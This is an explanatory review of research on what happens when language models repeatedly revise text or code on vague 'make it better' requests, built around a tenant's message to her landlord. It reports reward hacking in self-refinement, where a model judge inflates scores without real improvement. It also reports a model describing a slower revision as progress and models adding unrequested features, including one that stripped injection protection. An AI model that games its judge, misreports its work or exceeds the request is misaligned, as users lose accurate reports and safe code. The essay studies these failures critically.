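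Asking for a paraphrase rules out returning the same text. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. The models tended to alternate between two wordings rather than keep finding new ones. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", then that it "acts as a protection", then "serves as a safeguard" again.

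The researchers scored this pattern as 1 minus the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. The score for polishing whole paragraphs, which is closer to Ana's request, was 0.86, meaning that each version differed from the one two rounds earlier by only 14% on average. A high score can mean that a text is alternating between two versions or that it has nearly stopped changing.

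The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues varied the prompt, raised the temperature or alternated between four models from three companies. So the preferred wordings are not specific to one model, which fits van Nuenen's finding that models from different companies edit in the same direction. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. If Ana changed a few words by hand between rounds, the next rewrite might well change them back.

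### Does the text get better?

A text can stop changing without having improved. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first and tenth versions of ten abstracts. It chose the tenth version every time and always gave it full marks for clarity, conciseness and style. On average, the style score rose by 0.6 points in the first round and by another 0.9 over the next nine, although those later edits were much smaller. Such small edits are unlikely to have made more difference than the first one. No person graded the abstracts, and model judges tend to favour model-written text.

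An earlier study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), did use human graders. It started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model scored each essay and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. The process was run once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4. Three people with a background in the humanities also graded each version, and none of them saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

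With GPT-3.5, the model judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores rose much less and fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores kept rising in the later rounds and the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller.

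This request came with criteria. The judge, the writer and the human graders all had the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. Grammar and punctuation was the only criterion on which both the judge and the graders saw steady improvement. On the other three, human scores for GPT-3.5's essays stalled after one round or fell in the last few rounds. Stating the criteria didn't prevent the drift, at least when they were as open to interpretation as "depth".

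One of GPT-3.5's essays shows that the judge rewarded restating a lesson. The essay described how a student learned to lead a school choral speaking team by having lunch with its members, and it ended with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The judge asked for deeper reflection, and GPT-3.5 added two sentences after the joke about how the experience had taught the student "the importance of building trust". The depth score rose from 7 to 9, even though the student had already explained the lesson and the essay no longer ended with the joke.

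In the next round, GPT-3.5 returned the essay unchanged. The judge had just praised the same text without reservation, but it lowered the score for detail from 9 to 7 and asked for more about how the student had built trust.

### Why the conversation matters

Pan and colleagues also had a copy of the same model score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds. Its scores for GPT-3.5's essays stayed close to the scores people gave. The inflated scores therefore seem to come from judging an essay within the conversation that produced it.

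The researchers varied how many earlier rounds the judge and the writer could see. When both saw the same number, there was a clear gap between judge and human scores, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model that see the same conversation misread the rubric in the same way. This is plausible, but with only 23 essays in each condition, the study could easily have missed a smaller gap.

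If Ana asks in the same chat whether the fifth version is better than the first, the assistant is in much the same position as the judge that saw the earlier rounds. She would probably get a more independent opinion by pasting both versions into a new chat.

Newer work has found related problems outside essay writing. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, became less accurate as it repeatedly revised its own solutions, whereas taking the most common answer from several independent attempts grew more accurate with more attempts. Errors in earlier drafts apparently lead to similar errors in later ones, although this model was one of the worst affected. In *FinLFQA* (2025), which tested long answers to financial questions, revision based only on a model's own feedback made the answers worse for every model tested.

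Self-review can also help. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) found that quality scores rose for about three rounds and then levelled off. None of these newer studies repeats Pan and colleagues' design with human graders and essays, so we don't know how much current models would drift on Ana's message.

### "Write better code"

Some meanings of "better" are much easier to test in code than in prose, because a program's speed can be measured and its answers checked without anyone's opinion. Woolf (2025) took advantage of this in *write better code*. The idea came from a 2023 fad in which people repeatedly asked ChatGPT to make an image "more" of something, and the pictures all ended up with cosmic scenery, whatever they started with.

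Woolf asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a program that takes a million random whole numbers from 1 to 100,000, picks out those whose digits add up to 30, and finds the difference between the largest and the smallest. The first version took 657 milliseconds. Woolf then typed "write better code" four times in the same conversation. A second experiment stated the criteria from the start, including speed and no unnecessary code, and later requests asked for further optimization. The table shows how many times faster than the first program each version ran, after Woolf had repaired the ones that crashed:

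| Version | "Write better code" | Stated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 59 |
| After 1 request | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| After 2 | 5.1 | 65 |
| After 3 | 4.1 | 100 |
| After 4 | 100 | 95 |

The open request eventually worked very well, but progress was uneven. Claude described its third revision as "even more sophisticated", but it ran slower than the second. The fourth was extremely fast and included performance logging, a procedure for shutting down safely and a decorative results table. Claude called these "enterprise-level features", although Woolf had asked only for the solution to a small puzzle.

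When the prompt stated criteria, the first answer ran 59 times faster and had much less clutter. The next three versions added up the digits incorrectly because they used a method that works for hexadecimal (base 16) numbers. One of these ran 100 times faster, more than any other version, so a speed test alone would have picked an incorrect program. In the fourth request, Woolf asked the model to fix the error, and the corrected program ran 95 times faster.

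Woolf never included the timings in the requests, so Claude couldn't use them to guide its revisions. They were useful only for choosing which version to keep. Without them, a user would have had to rely on Claude's descriptions, and Claude described the slower third revision as progress. Woolf tested one model on one puzzle, so the exact speeds matter less than how unevenly they changed.

By 2026, Woolf had largely stopped making open-ended requests. In *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail*, Woolf (2026) argues that people can't expect such requests to produce what they want, because they have requirements they haven't noticed. Woolf gave Claude Opus 4.5 a file of standing rules and added a new one whenever the model did something annoying. The rules include bans on emoji and on comments that only repeat what the code obviously does. According to *the skeptic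 who got benchmaxxed*, Woolf also developed an eight-step process for writing algorithms, whose first step includes creating speed tests.

### Security flaws over ten rounds

A program can become faster and gain features while becoming easier to attack. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) gave GPT-4o ten C and Java programs that experts and scanning tools had checked for security flaws. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request, and no person edited the code between rounds. One kind was unspecific, such as "Please improve this code to make it better", which is almost exactly Ana's request applied to code.

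The researchers found 67 distinct flaws, 14 of them critical, under the unspecific requests. Across all four kinds of request, programs averaged 2.1 flaws in the first round and 6.2 in the last three. In one case, GPT-4o simplified a program's database queries and removed the protection against injection attacks, in which someone types a database command into a form field. It later added caching and other features that nobody had requested, and these contained further flaws.

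Programs that became more complicated also tended to have more flaws, with a correlation of 0.64. This may explain part of the harm from open requests, because a model that treats extra features as an improvement creates more places for mistakes. But the original programs had no known flaws, so the count could not fall. The study also did not compare the models with programmers making ten rounds of changes.

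Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment on 24 programs in Python and Java, again with four kinds of request. After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of the programs had more flaws than at the start, according to an automatic scanner. The two studies agree on which requests were the safest and the riskiest:

| Request | Distinct flaws found (Shukla and colleagues) | Programs that ended with more flaws (Chen and colleagues) |
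|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve speed or efficiency | 124 | 38.2% |
| Improve, without saying how | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

The percentages are approximate, since none of them corresponds to a whole number out of 24 programs. Even requests to improve security made some programs worse.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three newer models, GPT-5-nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, this time counting only critical and high-severity flaws. The share of programs that got worse was 10.5% for GPT-5-nano, 6.2% for Claude and 4.2% for DeepSeek. The average number of such flaws hardly changed for any of them. These figures combine all four kinds of request and can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 43.7%, which includes minor flaws.

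Claude Opus 4.5 also reviewed the programs for reliability problems, such as unfinished functions. After ten rounds, it found more of these problems in 42.5–52.5% of the programs, depending on which model had revised them. The average number of problems still fell slightly for GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek, so improvements in other programs must have offset the increases. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a clear average increase, of 0.85 problems per program.

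In Laban and colleagues' test, 17 of 19 models preserved Python files almost perfectly through 20 edits with exact instructions. Those edits were reversible and added no features, so they are only loosely comparable to repeated requests to "make this better", but the result suggests that letting the model decide what to change damages code more than the number of rounds does.

### Adding an outside test

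Repetition is more likely to help when each round has to pass an outside test, meaning a check that doesn't depend on the opinion of the model doing the revising, such as a timer, a set of test cases or a human reader. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that extra rounds of security repair were useful only when each round produced a change that could be checked clearly. The gains were most obvious in single files. In whole projects, later rounds often dealt with the side effects of earlier repairs.

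Outside feedback also has to be good, and the model has to be able to use it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites earlier work in which poor feedback limited code repair. In *FinLFQA*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved its answers with feedback from a much larger Llama model, but a 1-billion-parameter model did not.

A test that checks too little can give false reassurance. Chen and colleagues tried rejecting any revision by GPT-5-nano in which the scanner found a new flaw. The share of programs with more flaws visible to the scanner fell from 11.5% to zero, but the share with more hidden security problems, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5, rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. If each method covered the same 96 series of revisions, that is a rise from 12 to 20, which could be chance. Even if it is, passing the scan clearly didn't eliminate the hidden problems.

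In one of the paper's examples, a model asked to simplify some code deleted the function that checked what users had typed. The scanner didn't flag the deletion because it looks for known dangerous patterns, not missing safeguards. Chen and colleagues therefore built a system that lists the important safeguards before each round and rejects any revision that removes one. It also runs the scanner and the program's own tests, limits the size of each change and tells the model why earlier revisions were rejected. With this system, hidden security problems increased in only 2.1% of cases.

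Ana could do something similar by checking after each round that the nine days, the missed Tuesday visit and her daughter's cough are still in the message. She can't check this way whether the tone will get the boiler fixed, and won't know until Mr Doyle replies.

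## Do writers and readers prefer the improved version?

Ana may like the polished message while Mr Doyle finds it stiff and a professional editor thinks neither version is good. In studies, writers seem mostly content with text that a model helped produce. Readers who aren't professional writers often slightly prefer the model's version, while professionals usually prefer a human's. Few of these studies match Ana's request exactly, since some gave the model guidelines and others started from text that a model had written.

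### Writers judging their own text

In the study of essays about money and happiness, people who used a model heavily were about as satisfied as people who wrote alone, even though their writing lost its personal voice. People probably care more about voice in something like wedding vows.

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people worked on personal texts such as vows, apologies and condolence letters. The study was pre-registered, meaning the team recorded its hypotheses and main analyses in advance. Each participant wrote two texts alone. For four others, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft, and they edited the draft to sound like themselves. This reverses Ana's request, since the person improves the model's text, but it still shows how much of a model's style a writer will notice and remove.

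To compare styles, the researchers used a program trained to recognize texts by the same author. Editing brought the drafts closer to the participant's own writing, with Hedges' *g* of 0.55 (which can be read like Cohen's *d*), and further from other model-written text (−0.41). It moved a draft more towards that participant's style than towards anyone else's. But the edited texts were still much more like the model's writing than like the participants' unassisted writing (1.43). They also resembled one another more than the unassisted texts did (1.42).

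The participants didn't seem to notice, and rated the edited texts as almost exactly as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone (a difference of 0.01). When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 chose editing a model's draft, 20 chose writing alone and three chose using the draft as it was. Those who preferred to write alone cared more about originality than the others, but the two groups gave similar weight to style.

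Either the participants overlooked traces of the model, or the program was measuring things that don't matter to people. The program's scores correlated at only 0.24 with the participants' own ratings, so a low score is weak evidence that a text will feel wrong to its author. The comparison was also a little unfair, because the researchers might, for example, compare someone's vows with that person's apology letter, and people write those a little differently.

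The edits show that a personal style is hard to define in advance. One participant cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Others added phrases such as "She will forever be a part of our lives", which a writing teacher would probably cross out.

### Readers who don't know which version is which

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) is the reader study that comes closest to testing an open improvement request. Miletić and Falk took paragraphs from 2022 papers on language technology, mostly from the introductions, and had GPT-3.5 revise them with ten prompts collected from colleagues and students. Some prompts gave no criteria, such as "Improve the following", while others asked for better coherence or readability. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 pairs of originals and revisions without being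 told which was which. Two of them judged each pair.

Here Cohen's *d* is the average preference divided by its standard deviation, so zero means no preference. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, we can also convert it into the share of ratings that favoured the model's version:

| Quality | *d* in favour of the model's version | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.38 | 65% |
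| Excitement | 0.26 | 60% |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 55% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.10 (not significant) | 54% |

Judges preferred the model's versions, but roughly a third of the clarity ratings favoured the original. The preference for the model's versions on authenticity is more surprising, because nobody had asked the model for authenticity and many people would expect a rewrite to lose it. Judges disagreed strongly on authenticity and trustworthiness, with some clearly favouring the human text and others the model's.

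The researchers' choice of pairs may have helped the model. They picked 200 by hand from the 300 pairs that differed most, leaving out noisy examples and obvious model artefacts that a real user would sometimes get. But GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and a current one might do better.

A second study, *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), found no preference among readers who judged blind. It showed 69 people with a background in machine learning or statistics three abstracts of the same paper: one by the paper's authors, one that Llama 3.1 8B had edited from the authors' version, and one that the same model had written from the full paper. Readers preferred the edited version in 45% of comparisons and each of the others in 27–28%. But half of the readers had been told where each abstract came from, and they chose the edited version 55% of the time. Those figures imply about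 34% for the readers who hadn't been told, which is very close to the 33% expected by chance.

Those readers also couldn't tell the versions apart. They identified the source of 35 abstracts out of 98, when guessing would get about 33.

The two studies may disagree for several reasons. Authors usually polish an abstract more than an ordinary paragraph, which leaves a model less to improve. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, and its prompt included a publisher's guidelines on length and content, so the request was not open-ended. With only 98 blind comparisons, the study could also have missed a modest preference.

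A preferred text isn't always quicker to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared human texts with model rewrites using a program that predicts reading times. The rewrites were shorter and had slightly lower predicted reading times overall, but a higher predicted time per word, which fits with models' use of longer and rarer words. The study did not time actual readers.

### Who has the most to gain?

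A writer who struggles with English or with workplace writing has more to gain from a model's defaults than a novelist does. *Can ChatGPT Do the Same?* (Janssen, Raven and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the best-known evidence, an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) in which professionals such as marketers and consultants wrote workplace documents, including press releases. Those with access to ChatGPT finished 40% faster, and graders rated their texts 18% higher. Less experienced writers benefited the most. Participants could use ChatGPT to draft as well as revise, so the gains don't all come from improving existing text.

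For second-language writers, the case for the improved version rests more on what readers penalize. Some of Akpinar and colleagues' readers complained about grammar and punctuation in the human abstracts. One assumed that a human abstract was by "a non-English speaker", then decided that a language model might have written it. The same reader also suspected that a model had written a human abstract that was "not good academic writing". So readers may think less of a writer who leaves the mistakes in, and may still suspect that a model wrote the text.

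That is a good argument for correcting mistakes, but a weaker one for a model's other changes. The earlier studies of essays by Asian students measured wording, so they don't show whether the students or their readers preferred "a significant social problem" to "the social problem".

### What professional editors do with an open request

Janssen and colleagues gave four Dutch business letters to three editors, each with more than 20 years' experience, and told them only to make each one "a good letter". The researchers chose this wording because, they say, clients never give more specific instructions. They then had ChatGPT rewrite the same letters with three prompts. The simplest asked for a "reader-friendly" text, another asked for level B1, the intermediate level on the European scale of language ability, and the third set out eight steps based on how the editors had worked.

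Software for measuring the readability of Dutch gave these average scores:

| Measure | Originals | Editors | ChatGPT, "reader-friendly" | ChatGPT, B1 | ChatGPT, eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar words | 1.85 | 1.47 | 1.89 | 1.25 | 1.44 |
| Clause length | 9.9 | 8.5 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Personal pronouns | 106 | 135 | 96 | 142 | 130 |

Without being told to, all three editors aimed for roughly B1 level and moved the essential information closer to the start. They used more familiar words, shorter clauses and more pronouns. With the simplest prompt, ChatGPT used slightly less familiar words, slightly longer clauses and slightly fewer pronouns, as models did with English stories, although with four letters these changes could be chance. Yet that prompt named a criterion that should have led to plainer language. When asked for B1, ChatGPT came close to the editors.

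The differences in content were more serious. One letter told an employer how to claim benefits for an employee's maternity leave. ChatGPT's "reader-friendly" version opened by congratulating the employer on "the upcoming expansion of your team", which wrongly implied that the employer was gaining a staff member. It also left out the rule for deducting sick days from the leave. The original told the employer to apply between four and two weeks before the leave starts. ChatGPT replaced that window with two deadlines, no later than four weeks before and no later than two weeks before.

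One editor, Ann, explained in her version that the leave is normally six weeks before the birth and ten after, and gets longer if the baby is late. Most of this wasn't in the letter, so she must have known it or worked it out. Another editor, Hank, said that in a real job he would ask the client whether the letter needed sending at all.

Janssen and colleagues judged the versions themselves instead of using a panel of readers, and may have been a little generous to the editors. They describe the editors' letters as free of errors, but Ann's version drops the original's advice to agree on a return date and working hours, which ChatGPT kept and made clearer. She also changed "will be determined" to "we determine" in a sentence about a benefit, which seems to give the sender a decision that belongs to the benefits agency. The ChatGPT versions date from late 2023 or early 2024, and a current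 model might well avoid the congratulations.

### What professional writers dislike

Professional writers have also described the faults of model prose in some detail. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024), 18 writers with creative-writing training edited 1,057 paragraphs of fiction, travel writing and similar genres by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They made 8,035 edits and assigned each to one of seven faults:

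| Fault | Typical problem |
|---|---|
| Awkward wording | "Seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do |
| Poor sentence structure | Long, run-on sentences |
| Unnecessary exposition | Explaining what the reader can already infer |
| Cliché | Worn-out phrases and comparisons |
| Purple prose | Ornate description that says little |
| Lack of detail | General statements where a scene needs particulars |
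| Inconsistent tense | Switching between past and present |

The first four accounted for 83% of the edits, and the mix was similar for all three models. The prompts had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing where each version came from. With 1 as the best rank, the versions edited by a writer averaged 1.5, those edited by a model 2.0 and the unedited ones 2.5. By these experts' rankings, models improved their own prose, but only about half as much as a writer did. The models also had a lot of help, since they were given definitions of the faults and examples of how writers had fixed them.

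A writer had already marked the faults in half of the paragraphs, and the model had to find them itself in the rest. Marking them made no difference to the average rank. The hard part was writing something better, whereas in RefineBench's exam-style problems it was finding what to fix. If this holds for Ana's message, telling a model which sentence is weak may not be enough to get a good one back.

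The professionals didn't agree on everything either. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two made about six each. They often picked the same passages but gave different reasons. For example, one writer would call a passage a cliché and another would call it purple prose.

More recent evidence suggests that the public doesn't share their taste. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), two groups compared excerpts by expert writers with excerpts by prompted models. Among 28 readers with a postgraduate degree in creative writing, the odds favoured the human excerpts by a factor of nearly eight for quality. The 516 college-educated general readers leaned towards the AI excerpts, choosing them for quality in 50–62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

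These were new literary texts, not revisions. A professional's objection to cliché matters a lot in a short story but hardly at all in a message about a boiler. Still, the split means a model could please most readers while making a text worse by the standards of professional writers.

### How far do individuals differ from the average?

Average results can also hide differences within a group. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each user's ranking with the ranking from everybody's votes. It used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and around 0 when they are unrelated.

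The average was 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, and 57% of users scored below 0.1. The average was 0.43 with Elo ratings, a chess system that adjusts two competitors' scores slightly after each result. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people, and suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual tastes.

The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 looks more like noise. Both figures come from the same votes by the same people, so a difference in taste can't explain it. With 20 models and an average of 59 different queries per user, a typical model appeared about six times per user. A model that would win 60% of its comparisons with a particular user in the long run would still lose most of its first five about 32% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can also give extreme scores to a model that has won or lost all of its few comparisons,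 while Elo ratings change only gradually.

These figures can't show whether users differ as much as Gârbacea and colleagues think, though they may well. It would help to split each user's votes in half and check whether the ranking from one half predicts the other. If it doesn't, the user's own ranking is no better a guide than the average. The votes also date from 2023, when the models were very different.

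### The best answer depends on who asked

Judges sometimes disagree because they imagine different users. If one judge thinks Ana is writing to a friendly landlord and another thinks she is writing to a tribunal, they will choose different versions even if they have the same taste in prose.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations*, using questions that people ask chatbots. For example, a cheerful answer to "Is coffee good for you?" might suit most people but not someone with high blood pressure. They had models invent follow-up questions with plausible answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". People and model judges then compared pairs of answers under three conditions, in which nobody saw this context, only the judges saw it, or both the judges and the models answering the question saw it.

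Context could reverse which of two models won overall. It also raised agreement by about 3 to 10 percentage points among model judges and 3 to 5 among people, though not all of the human increases were statistically significant. Judges cited style or other surface features to justify their choices 5 to 7 percentage points less often. This suggests some of the preference for well-formatted answers in arenas comes from voters having little else to judge by. The effect might be smaller for voters who ask a question they care about, since they already know their own circumstances.

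Malaviya and colleagues also examined whose needs a model's answers fit when it knows nothing about the user. Default answers seemed to suit people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries better than people elsewhere. This finding is tentative because human and model judges agreed only weakly to moderately on it.

The personal texts in Baumler and colleagues' study also support this. Some participants changed the draft to British spelling, and others added religious language to eulogies and condolence letters, in one case taken from a Church of England eulogy. Writers whose norms match the model's don't have to make these small changes.

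Direct evidence on dialect is hard to find. A model that treats formal standard English as better could easily "correct" a phrase that is normal where the writer lives. Whether the writer would mind probably depends on the text. Someone might welcome the change in a job application but hate it in a eulogy. To find out, researchers would need to ask speakers of the dialect, because judges from elsewhere might take the original phrase for a mistake.

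### When readers learn that a model helped

Blind ratings don't account for the fact that readers of real correspondence may find out that AI was used. Most of the research that Akpinar and colleagues review found that disclosure hurts. In one study, readers rated identical texts far higher when they were labeled "Human" than when they were labeled "AI". In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, disclosing the use of AI consistently lowered trust in the person or organization. Another study found that disclosure didn't change how much readers trusted the text, but they saw its author as less qualified and thought less effort had gone into it.

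Akpinar and colleagues' own results showed the opposite, as readers clearly preferred the edited abstracts only when they knew about the editing. All of these readers had used language models, and most worked in or around the technology industry. They also knew from the label that a person had written the original. Readers may object much less to a model that edits than to one that replaces the author.

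Readers seem to judge an abstract more harshly when they suspect a model edited it than when they are told so. Readers who had to guess gave their lowest average ratings, on trust, clarity and every other quality measured, to abstracts they believed a model had edited. The differences were small and could be chance, and readers may have suspected editing because they already disliked the text. Readers also disagreed about whether authors should have to disclose such help. About 39% strongly supported disclosure, while another 35%, the most enthusiastic about language models, tended to oppose a general rule.

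We know even less about whether writers later regret sending the edited version. Baumler and colleagues asked people what they thought of their vows and apologies right after editing them, and nobody received the texts. A recipient would know how the writer normally sounds, and might notice traces of the model that the writer had missed. To measure regret, researchers would have to let people send their texts and ask them again after the replies arrived.

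## Should the model guess, ask, or change less?

When Ana asks for a better message, an assistant has roughly four options. It can guess what she wants and rewrite the message without comment. It can state its assumptions and then rewrite. It can ask her a question first. Or it can make the smallest edit that helps and show her what changed. It can also combine these, for instance by fixing the punctuation and then asking about the rest.

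The best evidence on guessing comes from studies of prompts for new text, and the best evidence on asking and assuming comes from studies of research questions. Neither involves editing, so we have to be careful in applying them to Ana's message.

### How often do models guess right?

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet unstated requirements when explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as opening with a summary or warning travellers about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of them, and automatic checks tested the answers against all 20.

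When a prompt left out a requirement, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B met it less often, by 22.6% on average and by as much as 93.1%. Still, in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did so most often for format requirements (70.7%) and least often for requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), like the weather warning.

Models may not be guessing what the user wants when they meet an unstated requirement. A model that avoids special characters in every answer will meet a requirement to avoid them without working out anything about the user. GPT-4o also helped to propose the requirements, which may have biased the list towards things that models do anyway. Most of what Ana wants depends on her situation, such as whether Mr Doyle usually responds to politeness and whether she plans to renew the lease, and the models did worst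 on requirements of this kind.

A model can also have a decent success rate on each requirement but a poor one on all of them together. If Ana has four unstated wishes and a model meets each one 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all four only 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

Guesses can also change without warning when a company updates its model. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. When a prompt didn't state a requirement, the success rate fell by more than 20% after an update in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated it. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim without being asked.

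Models meet a smaller share of requirements when a prompt states many of them, so the obvious remedy of stating everything has a drawback. They met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt stated only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but many of the failures did not involve such conflicts. GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples, when requested, fell by 81.3%.

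Yang and colleagues then used a program to search for the best subset of requirements to state. The resulting prompts were more than 40% shorter and worked slightly better, because they left out much of what the model did by default. Newer models probably handle long lists better. But Ana would still do better to focus on the one or two things a model is likely to get wrong, with an instruction such as "don't soften the part about Tuesday", and leave out requests for correct spelling.

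### Does it help to state an assumption?

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web many times and write a long report with citations. They first examined how three junior researchers had reworded their questions after a disappointing report. The original questions mostly lacked precise technical terms, preferences about the answer, or limits such as a place or period.

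The team had a model remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks, and ran the full and stripped versions through three agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each report from 0 to 1 against what the full question had asked for. The table shows the results on one benchmark, ResearchQA, when the questions had lost all three kinds of detail:

| Agent | Score, full question | Score, stripped question | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did neither |
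|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.610 | 0.215 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.840 | 0.334 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Scores fell by 60% or more, and most reports gave no sign that anything was missing, though on another benchmark DR Tulu stated an assumption about half the time. Citations stayed about as accurate, so many of these reports were well-supported answers to the wrong question. For example, one question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score halved.

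The information missing from Ana's request is mostly her preferences. When only the preferences were removed from a question, no agent asked for clarification in more than 2.1% of runs on any benchmark. The drop in quality was also smaller, and often not statistically significant. But a research report can be useful even in the wrong format, whereas Ana's preferences determine almost everything about how her message should read.

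Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of the four conditions, reports that stated one lost more quality than reports that didn't acknowledge a gap. In one case, the full question named a species of fungus that traps worms in nets, while the stripped version had only "a fungus". DR Tulu said it would cover two different biological systems, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

This doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is large. If so, the reports with stated assumptions were written for harder questions. To separate the effect of stating an assumption from the difficulty of the question, researchers would have to randomize whether the agent states its assumption on the same stripped questions. Stating an assumption is useful mainly because the user can correct it, but the scores cover only the first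 report, written before a user could do so.

The scores may also be unfair to models that ask questions. A reply that only asks a question contains no report, so if the judge marked such replies down, part of GPT-5.4's drop in score is a penalty for asking.

### Correcting a wrong guess

If a model guesses wrong, Ana can explain what she meant and get another version, but it will probably be worse than if she had explained at the start. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions for coding, maths and other tasks into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. The 15 models they tested averaged 90% when they got the whole instruction at once and 65% when it arrived gradually. Performance dropped even in two-turn conversations.

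When details arrived gradually over a conversation, the models' best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. Laban and Hayashi found that models often offered a full solution too early, filled in missing details with wrong assumptions, and kept relying on that solution after the actual details arrived.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and real users might guide a conversation better than simulated ones. If the result holds for editing, though, a question before the first draft helps more than a correction after it. It also suggests that when a rewrite isn't what Ana wanted, she should open a new chat and paste in her original message with the missing detail, instead of asking for corrections in the same chat.

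### What OpenAI tells its models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. If a request is unclear, the assistant should usually "take a stab at fulfilling the request" and mention what further information would help.

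Two examples show when OpenAI wants the model to ask and when it wants it to guess. A user who wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband should get questions about tone and shared memories, since a generic card would be no use. A user who asks about colleges in Rochester should get an answer for Rochester, New York, with a note that the assistant can look up a different Rochester. Ana's message falls between these. Her draft contains enough facts for a first attempt, but there is no obvious best guess about what she wants from Mr Doyle.

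The Spec tells the assistant to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. We can write this as a simple rule, in which a question is worth asking if

*q* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C*

Here *q* is the time it takes to answer, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of a wrong guess without and with the answer, and *C* is the time a wrong guess wastes. Suppose a wrong version would waste five minutes of Ana's time, and asking what she wants from Mr Doyle would cut the chance of one from 50% to 20%. The question saves her 1.5 minutes on average, so it is worth asking if she can answer in one minute. Asking whether she prefers "Thanks" or "Kind regards" might cut the chance only to 45%, which saves 15 seconds. *C* is much larger if she might send a wrong version without noticing, because she could then go another week without heating.

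A separate rule says that when a user asks the assistant to transform a text, for example by translating or reformatting it, the assistant "should not change any aspects of the text" that the user didn't ask to change. In one example, a user wants type annotations added to a short program that also seems to contain a bug. In a chat, the assistant should add the annotations and point out the bug without fixing it.

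This rule is clear enough for "translate this" or "fix the grammar", but it gives little guidance for "make this better", because Ana has asked for changes without saying which. A cautious reading of her request would leave her facts and her complaint alone, but it could also be read as permission to revise everything. In the Spec's nearest example, a user asks for code to be rewritten "to be more efficient". The assistant asks a clarifying question, but the app's developer had already told it to ask whenever a request is ambiguous.

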